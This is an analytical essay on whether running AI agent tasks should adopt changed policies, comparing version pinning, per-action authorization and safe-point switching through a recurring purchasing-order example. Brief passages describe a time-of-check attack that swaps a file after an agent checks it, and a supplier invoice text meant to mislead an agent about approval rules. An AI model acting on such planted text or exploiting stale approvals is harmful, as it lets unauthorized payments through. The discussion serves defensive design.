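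The override can fail or, more subtly, create a new mixture of old and new rules. Restate's *Managing invocations* warns that a moved task will start to fail if the new code follows a different sequence from the old. In an example from Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026), three people approve an insurance claim, and then a bug in the currency conversion stops the payment. An operator restarts the claim just before the conversion, on corrected code, and keeps the three approvals. Keeping them is sensible if only the conversion has changed. If the new release also changed who must approve a claim, the old approvals would count under a rule that the reviewers never saw.

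Temporal has a fuller procedure for pinned workflows on a faulty version. According to Temporal's *Recover pinned Workflows after a bad rollout*, operators first stop sending new workflows to that version. The existing ones stay on it until somebody moves them, and the right method depends on their condition:

| Condition of the workflow | Can it safely start over? | Recommended recovery |
|---|---|---|
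| Still retrying, with its data intact | Yes | Start over on the last good version |
| Still retrying, with its data intact | No | Continue on a corrected version that can read the old history |
| Running, with recently corrupted data | No | Go back to the latest recorded task and continue on a corrected version |
| Already ended | Either | Start over, and repair critical outside effects separately |
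| Simple enough to replace | Either | End it if necessary and start a new one with the same inputs |

The purchasing order can't safely start over after step 6, because the agent might pay the $8,000 deposit again. It would have to continue on a corrected version, which developers may need to adapt to handle the old history. For workflows that run a very long time, Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* says that moving them to another pinned version "would just push the problem to the next build", and suggests switching them to Auto-Upgrade.

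Temporal's procedure can move many workflows with one command, so a manual override doesn't require handling them one at a time. But its index can be out of date and a search may miss some workflows, so operators have to repeat the command until none remain. The suggested searches look for workflows that have failed, timed out or become stuck. A purchasing agent that pays $32,000 on one approval would match none of these searches. An operator could search for all workflows still on version 7, but would already need to know that the policy change was serious enough to justify moving them.

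Both companies therefore concede that some changes must reach running tasks, and their approach differs from the live rule mainly in its default. That default is reasonable for a new report format or a better planning method, because delaying those changes does little harm. It is much harder to defend for a rule that stops fraud, since every affected task stays exposed until somebody overrides the pin. The override also brings back the original danger, because the model must then read a history from version 7 with the descriptions from version 8.

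## The case for checking the current policy at every action

In access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource, a permission holds at a particular moment. If a company dismisses an employee at noon, the badge that opened the office door that morning shouldn't open it in the afternoon. Likewise, a check at step 1 of an agent's task doesn't show that the policy still allows the action at step 50. This is the main argument for the live rule. The live rule also avoids the worst problem with pinning, because a correction to the policy reaches every running task at its next action.

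An old security principle called complete mediation requires a system to check every attempt to use a protected resource. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by making the authorization decision at each tool request, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. Agents need this even when the policy never changes, because they choose their steps as they go. Zhou and Zhang point out that the plan is often incomplete when a user hands over authority, so whoever approved the task may not have known what the later steps would be.

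### The gap between checking and acting

A program may check a fact and then act on it after the fact has changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The gap between the check and the action may last a fraction of a second in an ordinary program, but it can last days in the purchasing order.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this error in agents built on language models. For example, an attacker might replace a configuration file after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. On the paper's benchmark of 66 tasks, three defenses together reduced the rate of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. A later review of security for coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers devoted to the problem.

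The error also occurs in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 vendor notices about fixed flaws in which an agent did something its approval didn't cover. In 12 cases nothing had changed, and the approval had never matched the action. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. In one of these five, an agent product called OpenClaw carried out a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy, which is exactly the situation the live rule addresses. Thirteen of the 17 notices concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

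A well-behaved model can't always prevent unauthorized writes. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool request until a person approves it. It then runs the request without rereading the policy or the data. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during this pause in 23 runs, and all 28 resulting writes went through without authority. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so it couldn't stop the write.

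Checking again just before acting shortens the gap but doesn't close it. In another test, a program checked with the approval service a second time before updating a support ticket. This stopped the update if the approval had already been withdrawn, but not if it was withdrawn just after the second check. To close the gap, the service that makes the change must check the permission and make the change in one indivisible operation.

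### Permission that must continue during use

Traditional access control checks a user before granting access and then leaves the access open. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed a broader approach called usage control. They distinguish pre-authorization, which is a check before use begins, from ongoing authorization, which repeats the check while use continues. Their basic rule for pre-authorization is:

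allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the subject who wants access, o is the object, r is the right to use it in some way, and ATT stands for attributes. The rule means that s may exercise r on o only if the test preA succeeds on the current attributes of s and o. For the purchasing agent, r could be the right to pay, and one attribute of the order could be its number of approvals. The arrow means that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, so a company can add further requirements.

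In usage control, the use itself can change attributes. If a customer pays by the minute from a prepaid balance, the system has to reduce the balance during use to prevent overuse. Park and Sandhu also describe checking throughout a session whether someone has revoked the user's access, which they say systems rarely did at the time.

The kind of authorization an agent needs depends on what counts as one use. If the whole purchasing order is a single use, the system needs ongoing authorization for two weeks. If every tool request is a separate use, a check before each request is nearly as effective and simpler to build. But it wouldn't stop a long action that had already begun, such as an export of a million customer records.

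Login systems have a similar problem. According to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation establishes global standards for real-time identity security*, a session often lasts days or weeks after one login, and companies had to either make people log in repeatedly or accept the risk. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. Under this standard, one system notifies others when something relevant changes, and they can reduce or end the user's access. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) gives an example in which a session ends because of a policy violation and the user is told that their device no longer complies.

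Sending messages takes less work than constant checking, but messages protect a company only if they arrive and the receiving system acts on them. Products can comply with the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) without supporting every use case in it. The messages report a change in a user's access, such as the end of a session, but don't supply a new purchasing rule. They would suit a company that wants to shut an agent out of a system, but to require a second approval for the $32,000, the company would still need payment software that checks version 8.

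### How two correct checks can overspend

Checking the current policy isn't enough if the facts it depends on change before the action. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorization. In their example, a team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents then each try to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts:

1. The system checks the first transfer. The total would be 10, so it allows the transfer.
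2. The system checks the second transfer before the first has gone through. The total would again be 10, so it allows this one too.
3. Both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11 credits.

Both checks were correct when the system made them. This is the same write skew as in the hospital example, with a budget in place of the on-call list.

Human approval makes the gap longer. Suppose a manager starts reviewing the first transfer when the team has spent 9 credits, and the second transfer goes through during the review. If the manager then approves the first transfer, that approval is stale because the credit it relied on has been spent.

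To prevent both problems, Peng and Wu require a form of serializability in which each action passes a policy check on the state just before it. Their prototype, MasuGate, does this in four steps:

1. It works out which facts the policy reads and which facts the action would change. In the example, both include the team's budget.
2. It locks those facts, so other actions that affect the same budget have to wait while unrelated ones continue.
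3. It evaluates the policy on current values and, if the policy allows the action, makes the change within the same database transaction.
4. If a person must approve the action, it records the request as pending. When the reply arrives, it evaluates the policy again with the current time and data, and can refuse the action despite the approval.

In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that could cover 50. Systems that checked first and acted afterwards let through about 80 on average, while MasuGate let through exactly 50.

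In a second test, some transfers waited one second for approval while others competed for the same budgets. Peng and Wu tried a fresh check, a hold that makes competing transfers wait, and a reservation that sets the needed credits aside and immediately refuses competing transfers.

| Method during the wait | Approvals that became unusable | Unrelated transfers finished, 8 teams | Unrelated transfers finished, 64 teams |
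|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Check again after approval | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
| Hold the affected budget | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Reserve the credits | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

The fresh check prevented overspending but made every approval useless, because in this test a competing transfer always took the credits first. Reservations kept the approvals usable but somewhat hindered other work when many teams were active.

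The third test simulated 256 purchases, with budgets, stock and approvals to check. With Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an average of 71.6 purchases went through, and 12.6 of them relied on permission that was no longer valid. With MasuGate, about 70.6 went through and all were valid. The purchases followed a script and involved no language model, so the test gives little evidence of how real agents would behave.

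Budgets and stock changed during these tests, but the policy's text didn't. The results therefore support checking at the moment of action, but they don't show how well MasuGate would handle the arrival of version 8. Its reservations could cause a problem, because an approved request may use its reservation instead of being evaluated again. The $32,000 could still be available while the second approval was missing, so a company would have to check the policy version as well as the reservation.

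### Continuous authorization for agents

Several research groups proposed similar checks for agents in 2026. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists seven systems from that year that move enforcement closer to the moment an agent acts. The systems differ mainly in what they compare at that moment.

Santos-Grueiro requires all the evidence for each action to belong to one complete justification, so that software can't assemble a permission from unrelated parts. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the change for that version but later withdraws. Software that checks separately for a live approval and a current version number finds both, although the only live approval is for version 7. The same could happen with purchasing rules if the software checked that an approval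 existed and that the policy was current, but not that the approval met the current policy. The proofs assume that the policy stays fixed, so they don't cover the moment when version 8 replaces version 7.

He and Yu come closer to that case because their check at commit also records which policy the model saw while reasoning. An investigator could then tell whether an agent ignored the rules or reasoned from a version that had since changed.

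An agent's authority can also shrink without any edit to the policy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose authority depends on evidence that it performs safely under certain market conditions. The system numbers each state of the agent's authority. For example, an order receives permission under number 41 and joins a queue. New evidence then lowers the trading limit, and the number becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it and requires a new decision. The number stays the same if a change doesn't affect the agent's authority. Shajari tested this only with trading scenarios and a simulated broker.

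These guarantees depend on the service that carries out the action. A company can build a policy check into its own payment software, but its bank doesn't know about version 8 of the policy. Peng and Wu acknowledge that many outside services can't take part in a database transaction. They suggest reserving the money first, recording the intended payment under a unique identifier, sending it, and then using or releasing the reserved money depending on the result. They leave designing and testing this procedure to future work. Until such a procedure exists, the company's last reliable check is just before it sends the payment, and a later policy change may come too late to stop it.

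### Rules that count past actions

Checking the current policy at every action doesn't settle which earlier actions should count under it. This matters for any rule that depends on a running total or a required earlier step.

AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules of this kind for AWS's agent service. One example allows an agent to sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the past hour. Other rules can limit how often an agent does something or how much it spends. The software keeps a history of each session (a series of requests with the same identifier) and checks each new request against that history.

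If the company adds or updates such a rule, the software ends all active sessions that use these rules. The agent's next request fails, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history. According to AWS, a session's history has meaning only under the rules in force when the session began. Restate makes a similar argument for pinning, but AWS instead makes the agent start again under the new rules.

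An empty history makes some rules stricter and others weaker. If a manager approved a share sale ten minutes ago, the new session has no record of the approval, so the agent has to get it again. But suppose an agent may pay out $10,000 in 24 hours and has already paid $9,000 when the company lowers the limit to $5,000. In its new session, the agent can pay another $5,000, for a total of $14,000, which is more than either limit allows. AWS warns that each new session starts a new count, and callers choose their own session identifiers, so a strict spending limit needs a total that covers all sessions.

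Peng and Wu's software counts past spending no matter which policy version was in force at the time, which can also be harsh. One of their sample policies limits a team to $1,000 in 24 hours, and a revised version limits it to $1,000 in seven days. A team that spent $900 on each of the last six days obeyed the old policy. The revised policy counts all $5,400, so the team can't spend anything for about five days.

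Counting old actions makes sense for a limit on total losses, since money spent under version 7 is still lost under version 8. It makes less sense for a rule meant to change future behavior. The new version should specify which past actions count, because otherwise the software's designers will make that choice for the company.

### Delays, repeated approvals and blocked tasks

Checking every action adds only a small delay for most agents. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checking permission, issuing a single-use permit and making a change together typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Twelve such checks would add less than a second to the two-week purchasing order. Competition between agents can be much more disruptive. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the others' permits out of date. Agents may also have to stop if the service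 that provides the evidence for a check fails, until it recovers.

A more serious worry is that people will receive so many approval requests that they start approving them out of habit, without reading them. A second signature would then add little protection. This seems plausible, but the tests by Peng and Wu and by Santos-Grueiro used simulated approvals, so they can't show how likely it is.

Defenders of the live rule can reply that checking every action doesn't mean asking a person every time, since software can count the approvals an action already has. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Janus that applies a user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining cases to an assistant, which can consult the user. The approval also has to depend on the right facts. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, any edit to a ticket canceled its approval, so agents were refused after changes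 to a field they had never read. Needless refusals can add to the requests that people have to approve.

The hardest objection is that the live rule can block a task halfway and leave no permitted way to continue. Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents that had to fix a bug and publish the result. After the agents had read their approval to publish to the live system, the experimenters withdrew it without notice. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had their first attempt refused. In 11 of 12 runs, they then published to a test system for which they had separate permission, and in the other run the agent stopped. This is encouraging, but the agents had instructions to use the test system if they lost the first approval.

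Agents did less well in a broader set of tasks. Of 108 policy changes during these tasks, 66 left no permitted way to finish. In the other 42 cases, the agent could recover, for example by completing a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered in 30 of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. A company can reduce the problem by writing an alternative into each new rule. Version 8, for instance, could send a large payment to a second approver instead of refusing it.

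The live rule can also reveal a problem late. If the purchasing agent's next few steps don't involve a payment, they won't trigger the new rule, and the agent could spend days arranging delivery before a check at step 11 shows that it needs another signature.

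## The case for switching at safe points

A pinned task can miss an urgent correction, and checking the policy at every action can stop a task halfway through a piece of work. The safe-point rule is meant to avoid both problems by moving a running task to the new policy only when the change can't split a unit of work, which is a group of steps that make sense only under a single version of the policy. A payment and the accounting entry that records it are one such unit. A request for approval and the manager's reply are another, if the reply contains only the word "approved".

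Software engineers have studied such moments since at least 1990, because they needed to replace parts of programs that had to keep running.

### Quiescence and version consistency

The obvious time to replace part of a program is when that part is idle. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, show why this isn't enough. In their example, a web portal handles a customer's request with the help of a login component and a processing component:

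1. The portal gets a security token from the login component.
2. The portal sends the request and the token to the processing component.
3. The processing component asks the login component to verify the token.
4. The processing component consults a database and completes the request.

The login component is idle between steps 1 and 3. But if an engineer replaces it during that time with a version that uses different encryption, the new version can't verify the old token. The request fails even though both versions work correctly on their own.

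In *The evolving philosophers problem*, Kramer and Magee (1990) developed general rules for changing a running system without examining each program's internal state. A component can be changed safely when it is quiescent, meaning that it is idle and no transaction, running or new, will use it until the change is complete. A transaction here is any sequence of actions that accomplishes a task, without a database's ability to undo it. To replace the login component, the engineer has to let current requests finish and hold back new ones. This is safe, but it delays requests that might never have reached the login component.

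In *Tranquility* (2007), Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues considered quiescence too strict. Their weaker condition allows an engineer to replace a component that a transaction hasn't used yet or won't use again. However, it treats the processing component's work as independent of the portal's, so it allows the faulty replacement between steps 1 and 3. When Baresi and colleagues tried it on a travel-booking program, the chance of an inconsistency was 5% to 10%, depending on the workload.

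Version consistency corrects this error. Ma, Baresi and colleagues (2011), in *Version-consistent dynamic reconfiguration of component-based distributed systems*, introduced the condition, which requires that for every transaction T:

there are no T₁, T₂ in ext(T) with h(T₁) = c and h(T₂) = c′

Here ext(T) is the transaction together with everything it sets off, directly or indirectly. h(T₁) is the component that carries out T₁, and c and c′ are the old and new versions of the component the engineer wants to replace. No transaction may use both versions, so the engineer can replace the login component before step 1 or after step 3, even while the request is still running.

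To apply this, each component records which running transactions have used it and which may use it later. The engineer can replace a component when it is idle and no running transaction that has used it may use it again. This rule excludes some moments when the update would be harmless, but Baresi and colleagues prove that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary update is correct at a given moment.

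They also measured the drawbacks of each approach. In one test, new booking requests arrived every 150 milliseconds on average, and engineers replaced a component that each booking used several times.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Quiescence | Delayed some requests by about 3 seconds |
| Version consistency, holding back some work | Delayed some requests by up to 2 seconds |
| Version consistency, running both versions side by side | Delayed requests by less than half a second |
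| Version consistency, waiting for a safe moment | Found no safe moment within 30 seconds |

Version consistency caused almost no delay for a currency converter that each booking needed only at an early stage. A safe point to switch is therefore hardest to find for a component that a task uses from beginning to end, such as an agent's policy.

The purchasing agent uses the policy at step 1, when it gets the approval, and again at step 11, when it pays. If the whole order counts as one transaction, version consistency allows no change between those steps, so the result is the same as under the snapshot rule. *Change Is the Only Constant* (Sokolowski, Weisenburger and Salvaneschi, 2022) gives a similar example of a program that books a hotel, a car and a flight, and may have to cancel the hotel if a later booking fails. If an update changes how the hotel component behaves, engineers can install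 the update safely only before the hotel booking begins or after the program can no longer need that component.

Supporters of safe points therefore have to divide the order into smaller units, such as its 12 steps. The company can then change the policy between units, but version consistency no longer guarantees that the whole order makes sense. Whether it does depends on what the agent carries from one version to the next.

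### Temporal's upgrade at continue-as-new

Chavis (2026), in *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*, describes a commercial version of this idea. A long Temporal workflow can use a command called continue-as-new to end its current run and start another with a fresh history. It passes its progress to the new run as input. Temporal now lets a pinned workflow change version at this point. If each software release contained one policy version, the purchasing agent could change as follows:

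1. The agent starts on the release with version 7 and stays pinned to it.
2. The company deploys a release with version 8, and Temporal's server makes a flag available to running workflows.
3. The agent finishes its current step, reads the flag and finds that a new version exists.
4. The agent saves its progress as input for the next run and calls continue-as-new with the upgrade option.
5. The new run starts from that input on version 8.

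Without the upgrade option, a pinned workflow keeps its old version even when it starts a new run. According to Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New*, developers can have the workflow check the flag periodically, or before it starts an outside action or a child workflow. The check before an outside action matters most for the purchasing agent, because a payment is hard to undo.

According to Temporal's documentation, a sleeping workflow doesn't detect a new version until it wakes and executes a step. An agent that wakes at step 11 and pays immediately could therefore pay under version 7. Operators can prevent this by sending idle workflows a signal that wakes them to check the flag.

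The new version must also be able to read the input from the old one, or the new run may fail on its first task. Compatibility is easy in Temporal's sample program, which passes on only a counter, but an agent has to pass on far more. Van Dongen and Guardiani's objection to short runs is stronger if the new run receives the raw history than if it receives a record that makes sense without the old instructions.

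### What an agent must carry across

In the model that Baresi and colleagues use, every update includes a state transfer function, which turns the old component's stored state into a starting state for the new one. An agent needs something similar for at least three kinds of information.

| Information | What the record should contain | Example from the purchasing order | Possible error without it |
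|---|---|---|---|
| Open commitments | What the agent has paid or promised, and what remains due | $8,000 paid at step 6 and $32,000 due at step 11 | The agent pays the deposit again |
| Approvals | Who approved which action, and under which policy version | One manager approved the $40,000 order under version 7 | The agent assumes version 8 needs no further approval |
| Stored results | Each value with its scale, source and date | A supplier risk score of 8 out of 10, where 10 is worst | The agent reads the score as 8 out of 100 |

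Open commitments include actions whose outcome is still unknown. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool requests against a formal policy and records every permitted action before sending it. If the outcome remains unknown, the system keeps the record, along with any part of a quota the action used, and doesn't automatically retry the action. Without this record, an agent that switched policy versions just after sending a payment might send it again.

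For approvals, Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the exact action, the state of the relevant data, and the details the person saw. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also ties permission to a policy version, and its system selects an action only if the versions match. An exact match would be too strict for the purchasing order, because it would discard the manager's signature when version 8 arrives, even though that signature is still one of the two that version 8 requires. When a user revises part of an agent's instructions, *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) proposes canceling only the affected permissions, keeping the others, and asking only for what is missing. For the order, this would mean keeping the first signature and requesting one more.

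The upgrade may also change the agent, for example by giving it a new model or new tools. An approval given to the old agent may not suit the new one. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) compares ways to handle this. One is to cancel an approval when even a single byte of the agent's stored state changes. This catches every change, but it also cancels approvals after many harmless ones. Another is to cancel an approval only when the agent's tools change, which misses other differences, such as a move to a new phase of the task.

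Stored results can be dangerous even if they look like simple reference numbers. In the travel example from Sokolowski and colleagues, an update changes the format of hotel booking numbers after the program has booked a room. If the program later has to cancel, it may fail to find the booking or cancel the wrong one.

A model that writes its own handover note can copy details incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a Qwen model correctly reported that an action was allowed but mistyped the reference to the data it concerned. Ordinary software should therefore copy amounts, reference numbers and policy versions into the note, while the model summarizes its reasoning.

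### Old instructions with new prohibitions

A company can also change the agent's layers at different times, pinning only the instructions and tool descriptions while the enforcement point applies every prohibition as soon as it takes effect.

The two layers can be separate pieces of software. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) placed a gate just before the program that runs an agent's tools and left the agent's instructions unchanged. The policy stayed fixed during each task, so the paper doesn't show what happens when only one layer changes.

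Under the split, an action goes ahead only if the agent proposes it under version 7 and the enforcement point allows it under version 8. New prohibitions therefore take effect immediately and new permissions take effect late, which is usually safer than the reverse. If version 8 had removed an approval requirement instead of adding one, the pinned agent would waste a little of a manager's time by asking for a signature it no longer needed.

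But the actions that both versions allow may not be enough to finish the task. Suppose version 7 requires the agent to pay suppliers by bank transfer, and version 8 requires a company card. An agent could complete the order under either version, but an agent pinned to version 7 proposes only transfers, and the payment software rejects them all.

Even a change applied to every layer can make a task impossible. *Agenra* (2026) reports that 24 of 67 systematic alterations to agent policies prevented agents from completing work that the original policy allowed. The researchers created these alterations for a test, so the figure doesn't show how often real policy changes block tasks.

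An agent that doesn't know why an action failed may propose it again. Sankar and colleagues measured this with five small Qwen models on customer-service tasks. In one version, the software reported only that the agent's request hadn't gone through. In the other, it also named the rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

| Result | Bare refusal | Refusal with the rule and a hint |
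|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later completed properly | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation reduced repeated attempts, but the small rise in completed tasks could be due to chance. Many refused actions had no permitted version, so a low recovery rate was partly unavoidable. The policy didn't change during these tasks. A pinned purchasing agent would face a harder problem, because the refusal would contradict the agent's instructions.

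The company should therefore tell the agent which rule blocked the payment and that the rule has changed. A useful notice might read: "Version 8 replaced version 7 on Tuesday. Payments above $25,000 now need two approvals. This order has one, so ask the finance director for the second."

The software should send this notice without waiting for the agent to request it. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents had a tool for checking whether their permission still held. A Qwen model never used it, so it was never notified that the permission had ended. The notice also needs a trusted source, because a dishonest supplier could write "the approval rule has changed" on an invoice. The payment software should still count the approvals itself rather than rely on the agent.

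Some agents will keep trying after a clear explanation. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard that tells the agent why it blocked a request and allows a fixed number of new attempts. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), once an agent reaches this limit, the software permanently blocks the request and alerts a person, who receives the full history. For the purchasing order, that person could get the second approval or move the task to version 8.

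Software could also correct the request itself. A search program by Sankar and colleagues, tested on recorded refusals, found a permitted correction for 88 of 252 requests with unsuitable values, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so their practical value is unclear. Such a search couldn't produce a missing signature, and it might defeat the purpose of a rule by cutting the $32,000 payment to $25,000 and leaving the rest for a second payment.

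### Long waits and emergencies

A task may take a long time to reach a safe point, and Sokolowski and colleagues note that simply waiting for one has no guaranteed time limit. The problem is worse for agents than it first appears, because policy changes are most likely to arrive during the longest gaps between safe points.

Suppose the 14-day order has 12 gaps between safe points. Ten last 0.2 days each, and two last 6 days each while the agent waits for a manager and a supplier. The average gap is about 1.2 days, which suggests an average wait of 0.6 days for a change that arrives at a random time. But the chance that the change arrives in a gap of length d is d/14, and the average time left in that gap is d/2. Adding up all the gaps gives:

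(10 × 0.2² + 2 × 6²) / (2 × 14) ≈ 2.6 days

The actual average is therefore more than four times the simple estimate, and the longest wait is 6 days.

The company can shorten these waits by letting the agent change version while it sleeps. The agent isn't in the middle of an action then, though it may be waiting for a reply. The new version can interpret that reply if the record of the request includes the policy version and the exact action. If both 6-day waits count as safe points, no change would have to wait more than about five hours. This wouldn't help the travel program if only the old version could cancel its hotel booking, so some tasks would still need a deadline after which a person decides what to do.

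Five hours is too long to wait in an emergency. If the company discovers that a supplier's bank account belongs to a criminal, the next payment to that account must fail, even if the agent hasn't reached a safe point. The split by layer makes this possible because the payment software can block the account immediately.

A sudden block can still interrupt a unit of work partway through. If it stops the agent after sending a payment but before recording it, the company's accounts will be wrong. An emergency rule should therefore block new payments but let the agent record earlier ones. Baresi and colleagues also warn that a blocked transaction may hold a resource that other transactions need. For instance, a blocked order might keep $32,000 of the department's budget reserved while other orders wait for it. The emergency rule would need to release that money or give the reservation an expiry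 time.

### An adoption instruction for each policy change

How soon a running task should adopt a change depends largely on what the change does. But Temporal's settings apply to a whole type of workflow, so a fraud rule and a new report format would reach the purchasing agent on the same schedule unless an operator intervened.

Instead, whoever writes a policy change could attach an adoption instruction that the company's software reads. It would have three basic settings:

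| Setting | Effect on a running task | Suitable change |
|---|---|---|
| Now | The enforcement point applies the rule to the next action, and the agent receives a notice | A ban on payments to a fraudulent account |
| At the next safe point | The agent finishes its current unit of work and continues under the new version | A new procedure for checking suppliers |
| Never | The task keeps the old rule until it ends, and only new tasks use the new one | A new format for order reports |

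One policy change may need to take effect at different times in different layers. Version 8 could make the payment software require two approvals immediately, while the agent receives its new instructions at the next safe point. The agent would then usually learn that it needs a second approval well before the payment at step 11.

The middle setting also needs a deadline and a fallback, such as "by Friday at noon, or pause the task and alert its owner". Otherwise, a task without a safe point would never switch to the new policy.

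Successive changes are harder to handle. Suppose version 8 exempts running orders from the second approval, and version 9 then bans a supplier with immediate effect. If the software moves an old order entirely to version 9, the order loses that exemption. To avoid this, the company could attach an adoption instruction to each rule instead of each version. The old order would then follow version 7 plus one rule from version 9, so the company would have to test the ban with every older version still in use. A ban is the easiest kind of rule to add this way because it only removes actions, but it could still remove the last permitted way to finish the order.

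## Telling whether a policy change affects a running task

An adoption instruction can set when a change reaches running tasks, but many changes make no difference to a particular task. A new limit on hotel prices, for example, has no effect on the purchasing agent's $40,000 order. If software could identify the tasks that a change does affect, the company could interrupt only those.

A change can affect a task by forbidding something the agent has already done or something it still has to do. Version 8 clearly affects the $32,000 payment at step 11, which now needs a second approval. Its effect on the $8,000 deposit, which the agent paid with one approval, depends on how the company reads the $25,000 limit. If the limit applies to each payment, one approval would have been enough under version 8. If it applies to the order's total, the deposit would have needed two.

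### Comparing a task's history with the new process

Workflow systems are programs that guide a business process, such as an insurance claim or a hospital treatment, from step to step. Their designers have had to deal with changes to running cases since the 1990s. *Workflow evolution* (Casati, Ceri and colleagues, 1996) sets out policies for handling these cases and formal criteria for deciding which can move to the new version of the process. The journal version, also called *Workflow Evolution* (Ceri, Pernici and Pozzi, 1998), points out that simple solutions often throw away finished work or lose the benefit of the change.

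This work led to the criterion that a running case may move to a new process if its history so far could have occurred under that process. For example, a simplified order has five steps: get approval, check the supplier, pay the deposit, arrange delivery, and pay the balance. The company then adds a second approval between the supplier check and the deposit.

| Last finished step when the change arrives | Could this history have occurred under the new process? |
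|---|---|
| Get approval | Yes |
| Check the supplier | Yes |
| Pay the deposit | No, because the second approval should have come first |
| Arrange delivery | No, for the same reason |

Moving an order is therefore unsafe from when the agent starts to pay the deposit until the order ends. If the company had required the second approval just before the balance was paid, all four orders could move.

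In *Supporting Workflow Schema Evolution By Efficient Compliance Checks*, Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam (2003) prove that software can usually apply this test by checking the current status of a few steps, without replaying each history. Adding a step is safe if none of the steps directly after it has started, and removing a step is safe if that step hasn't started. They also require that, under the new process, every step that has started would have read the same values and every finished step would have written the same values. An order would fail this condition if the agent had already used the price in the supplier's first quote and the new process took the price from the signed contract.

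In their prototype, they added a diabetes test to a medical treatment process with 2,000 running cases. The software moved the cases that met the criterion and left the others on the old version, and the checks took very little time. Some commercial products now offer a similar analysis. Flowable's *Assisted case and process migration* describes a tool that examines running cases and shows operators what would change before it moves anything. The tool moves a case together with its subcases, which would help when an agent has delegated part of its work.

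The basic criterion is too strict for work that repeats. If a hospital adds a step to a monthly treatment cycle, a patient in the third month has already completed two cycles without it, so the patient's full history could never have occurred under the new process. Rinderle and colleagues therefore check only the current cycle against the new process. If the patient has already passed the point where the new step belongs, the software moves the case to the new process when the next cycle starts. They argue that no medical team would accept a system that kept patients already in treatment from receiving a newly developed drug. An agent that pays a batch of invoices every morning could similarly switch to a new policy at the start of the next batch.

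### The part of a process where moving is unsafe

A second method checks only whether a task's present state exists in the new process, regardless of how the task reached it. *A Structural Approach to Dynamic Migration in Petri Net Models* (Pradhan and Joshi, 2020) uses this method to find the change region, the part of the old process from which a task can't safely move. Earlier researchers drew this region as the smallest block that contains every change and has one entry and one exit. That block includes every unsafe state, but it can also include safe ones, so some tasks wait unnecessarily.

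The exact set of unsafe states is:

unsafe states = R(old) − R(new)

Here R(old) is the set of states a task can reach in the old process, and R(new) is the corresponding set for the new one. The minus sign means we remove every state that appears in both.

Suppose the old purchasing process lets the agent check the supplier and the budget in either order, while the new one requires the budget check first.

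| State of the order | Exists in the old process | Exists in the new process | Can the order move now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither check finished | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the budget check finished | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the supplier check finished | Yes | No | No |
| Both checks finished | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An order with only the supplier check finished has no matching place in the new process. The agent would repeat the supplier check if the software treated neither check as finished, and would skip the budget check if the software treated both as finished. The simplest solution is to let the agent finish the budget check under the old process and then move the order to the new one.

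This method is more lenient than comparing histories. An order with both checks finished can move to the new process even if the agent checked the supplier first, which the new process doesn't allow. Pradhan and Joshi defend this leniency with the example of a university that asks applicants to type a statement of purpose into a text box, then replaces the box with a PDF upload a month later. Applicants who have already typed their statements couldn't have done so under the new process, but "statement complete" is a state in both versions, and it doesn't matter how they reached it.

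How a task reached its state matters a great deal for approvals. If both versions of the purchasing process have a state called "approved", an order with one signature would enter version 8 as if it had two.

Workflow researchers developed these tests mainly to stop cases from crashing, getting stuck or becoming inconsistent, so a test result doesn't determine which rule a task ought to follow. In the five-step example, the orders that can't move to the new version are the ones where the agent has already paid a deposit after only one approval. If the company added the second approval because of a fraud, these are the orders it most needs to examine, so leaving them on the old version because they failed the test would be a mistake.

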